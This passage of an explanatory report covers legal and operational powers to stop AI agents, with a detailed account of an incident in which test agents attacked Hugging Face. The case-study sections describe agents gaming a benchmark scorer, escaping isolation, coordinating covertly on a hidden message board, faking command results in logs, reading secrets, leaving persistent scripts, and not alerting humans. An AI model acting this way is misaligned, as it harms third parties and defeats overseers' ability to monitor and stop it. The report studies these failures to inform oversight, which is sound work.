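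The 80% figure also needs care. A catalogue of harm tends to miss systems that somebody stopped in time, because such cases rarely make the news. Under the coding rules, a system withdrawn only after the harm was complete also counts as not stopped. For instance, a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a child, but the case is still counted among the 972.

The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, and in about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had set in advance. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five. The number of legal gaps also depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that such content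 is hard to screen would classify many of those cases as technical.

### Laws that require a stop

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running:

| Law | Who has to act | What a public authority can do |
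|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider builds in a means to stop; the business using the system suspends it if it sees a risk | Order a recall, but not use the built-in stop |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users, when an agency asks | Require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, after a serious incident | Require a suspension or recall |

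Article 14(4)(e) of the EU rules requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Companies don't have to comply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

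The European Commission can separately require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In Korea, the head of any central agency may ask for an emergency shutdown. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the law doesn't settle which agency should act or which company should carry out the request.

None of the instruments in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. They also don't require a stop at several of these places at once, which may well be needed to stop an agent with helpers on other machines.

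### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government that has no law for stopping agents run by others may use one that is poorly suited to it. When the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain. The order is unpublished, so Perez's account relies largely on Anthropic's statements.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the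 method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

Everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A provider can limit a stop to one group of users only if it can tell who belongs to that group. It can identify the account or key behind a request, but a company's key may serve employees from several countries, as well as agents that run overnight and have no nationality.

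The withdrawal was therefore too broad, and it would also have been a poor way to stop a particular agent, because any customer whose agent program could switch to another provider's model could have kept it running. The cyber-defenders lost a tool they had been using against attackers, who could still use other models.

Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, after training a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Perez observes that existing rules contain almost nothing about how to restart a system after a stop.

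### Proposals in Congress and California

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government an emergency power of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also supports requiring developers to have a kill switch.

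The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that take more than $100 million of computing to develop and bring their operator at least $500 million a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the operator would have to be able to block accounts, disable particular abilities, reduce the system's computing power or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, such as when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour.

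The government would have no switch of its own. The company would carry out the order and confirm that it had done so, and officials could then check with audits and inspections. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach of Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered an incident that helped prompt it. The bill also wouldn't apply to someone running an agent privately on a downloaded model.

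California is considering a similar power. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after agents had broken out of several tests, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He published the results on 18 November, with advice from a panel of four experts (named in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

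The recommendations would let state officials order an immediate stop when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut them down. Legislators couldn't introduce bills to carry out the recommendations until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

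Perez proposes a power over the infrastructure instead. It would let an agency give orders to cloud companies, firms that host models, and the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. The three proposals also differ in when an order could begin and end:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The company operating the system | The developer | Firms that control the infrastructure |
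| What justifies it | An incident that has already happened | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Serious, imminent harm |
| How a company can object | Ask the department to reconsider, then go to court | Go to court and seek a temporary injunction | Prompt review |
| When it ends | No fixed limit | When the imminent danger has passed | After a short period, unless officials show it is still necessary |

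California's proposal would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

### Wrongful stops and dependence

The argument for a public power to stop agents is strongest when the operator has a reason not to act. A company may lose a lot of money by withdrawing its best model, and people outside the company bear much of the harm if it doesn't. Under most existing rules, the company also judges whether the danger is great enough to act.

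Officials can be wrong too, and may have little time or evidence. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a compliance website, Bureau of AI complains that summaries of the latest proposals don't specify what evidence would count as an emergency. The Kill Switch Act's list of incidents is clearer, but under it officials have to wait until something has gone wrong. Letting them act on warning signs could prevent more harm but would also lead to more wrongful stops.

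Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is about to cause serious harm, and that withdrawing it costs its customers $20 million a day. A one-day stop is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent exceeds $400 million, which is the cost divided by 0.05. A longer or broader order would cost more, so it would have to prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

| Order | Cost of the stop | Harm that would justify it |
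|---|---|---|
| All customers, 19 days | $380 million | $7.6 billion |
| All customers, one day | $20 million | $400 million |
| 2% of customers, one day | $0.4 million | $8 million |

If one day is enough to find out whether the danger is real, a short order is justified far more often than a long one. This supports Perez's suggestion that orders expire unless officials renew them. It also supports requiring operators to keep records that let them stop some customers without stopping all of them, though such records carry the same privacy risks as any identifier. An order limited to 2% of customers would prevent nothing if it covered the wrong ones.

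People can lose more than money when a model is withdrawn. A hospital may use the model to schedule operations, and a company may use it to monitor agents that run on a different model. Those agents would keep running without their monitor. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system.

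A backup that keeps the hospital working could also keep a dangerous agent running. If the fault lies in the agent's instructions or saved state, a replacement model may continue the harm. Operators therefore need to decide in advance which tasks may switch to a backup and which must stop. For example, the hospital's appointments could continue on an older model, while an agent that can move money would wait for a person to restart it.

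## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test of shutdown

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Unlike a drill, which tests a planned stop, the incident forced both companies to deal with agents they hadn't planned to stop.

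The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 discovered one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Agents left their isolation and reached the internet, and about 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

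Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

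These agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay switched on. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the others. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether agents resist shutdown, but a good deal about whether people can find and stop a group of them.

### Eleven weeks, from the first message to the last model

The events of 12 and 13 July in this table come from Wijk and colleagues, and the rest from OpenAI's technical report. Both came out on 26 August.

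| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first request for other agents in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | After agents overload the package store, OpenAI finds that they have administrator's rights there and takes it offline |
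| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alarm about activity inside OpenAI |
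| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model and its close relatives |
| 29 July | They find one more version and shut it down |

### Who could detect the agents

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack. The team that noticed the agents in late May saw them using the message board, and the staff who responded on 27 June also knew about it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know in early July that the board existed, or realise what the messages meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

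The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, which left plenty of time to act, but the decision about how to respond was wrong. Stopping that run wouldn't have prevented the attack by itself, because the attack came from agents launched later, but it might have led somebody to investigate the message board before the tests resumed.

Hugging Face had none of this background, yet it recognised the attack before OpenAI did. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security records, and that linking several signals exposed the intrusion. Investigators later recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That day was a Saturday, and the weekend may have slowed Hugging Face's response, since its *Security incident disclosure*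 (2026) explains that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Finding out whose agents they were took longer. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it couldn't tell which model the agents were using, or whether the attackers were running an open-weight model themselves (eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

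OpenAI made the connection only because later agents set off an internal alarm through activity that was not part of the attack. While investigating, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package store. Each company had evidence the other needed, and they identified the agents by comparing what they had.

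The agents didn't report one another. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in at least 96 of them an agent had replaced the recorded result of a command with a fake one. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if the monitors use logs other than the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

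### What came back after OpenAI changed it

OpenAI could change almost everything the agents ran on. In early July it revoked their credentials, rebuilt the package store and erased the messages in it. Three attempts to reach the internet through the new store failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later an attempt succeeded, and by that afternoon agents had started another message board.

Erasing the messages didn't change the model. OpenAI later found that during the main model's training, agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate, and that the training had reinforced this habit. Agents using that model could therefore reinvent the message board without seeing any record of the old one.

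The new board also made individual agents easy to replace. The agent that started it had limited time left, so it handed over its notes when another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues found that the second agent then organised the work of hundreds of others. When a fault returned some agents to an earlier state, their messages stayed on the board. A few agents left scripts that would send the others information about the scorer after the agents that left them had finished, and these scripts were much like orphans, except that they were created on purpose.

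On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to clean the store as well as stop the earlier agents.

Some of the activity was beyond OpenAI's control. The agents had placed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Shutting down every agent at OpenAI would have left the script running, although it would have received no new instructions.

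### Whose stop took effect

The stop that removed the most attackers may have been an accident. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, most likely in the mass exit at about 01:30. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, because the agents hadn't mentioned running out of budget at the same time, but the researchers don't know what that process was. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so the mass exit is hardly evidence that its shutdown procedures worked.

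Hugging Face deliberately and effectively stopped the agents, but only on systems it could control or get help with. It cut off their access on 13 July and asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's workspace that they were using as a base. The agents kept running at OpenAI. One attributed the resulting error to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

Only OpenAI could end the agents' runs. On 19 July it took OpenAI 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alarm to start ending them, and it presumably spent most of that time working out what the alarm meant. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the stop began. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to resist the stop itself.

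OpenAI sensibly stopped every run of the test, so it didn't have to work out which agents had joined in. But the main model and related models were also running elsewhere, so the shutdown continued until 23 July, and OpenAI missed a little-used version until 29 July. Stopping the runs also didn't remove what the agents had made. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running workloads, and disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages. A check for running agents alone would have missed the accounts.

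The agents also had ways to stop one another. When one asked on the board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If OpenAI had found the board in time and posted an order to stop, the agents might have obeyed it, but they could also have ignored it like any other request.

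### Research models with reduced safeguards

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that giving models the agent program and instructions from its coding product could reduce their attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original rate. If that is right, the incident is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way. A single event also can't show how often a shutdown would fail.

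Some of the failures had little to do with the unusual models, though. Responders anywhere could decide to let a suspicious run continue, and any company could overlook a copy of a model that few people use.

There is less independent evidence about OpenAI's response than about the attack. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and planned changes from their review. The account of the shutdown on 19 July therefore rests on OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. The model made mistakes, often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing.

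### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's most important change makes pausing the default. If an alarm summons safety, security and research staff and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless the responders had a reason to stop it.

The alarms come from AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had used these monitors mostly on its internal coding agents, and has extended them to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alarms go out at any hour, and the people who respond can end the experiment.

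In August OpenAI was still developing tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm, and to stop all work of a given kind across the company, such as every run of one test or every agent of one type. Ending tests automatically would help most when an alarm comes at a weekend, as it did on 19 July. OpenAI also planned to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, and to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an incident.

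As evidence for its new monitoring, OpenAI says that the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would then have been fast enough. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it gave no false-alarm rate. That rate matters more under the new rule, because every alarm that staff can't dismiss within half an hour interrupts somebody's work.

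The monitors also work only if agents keep reasoning openly. In July the agents faked command results because they thought a scorer would check them. Wijk and colleagues found no similar interest in disguising the agents' reasoning, which the agents seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read. Agents that expect a monitor to read their reasoning may write less freely.
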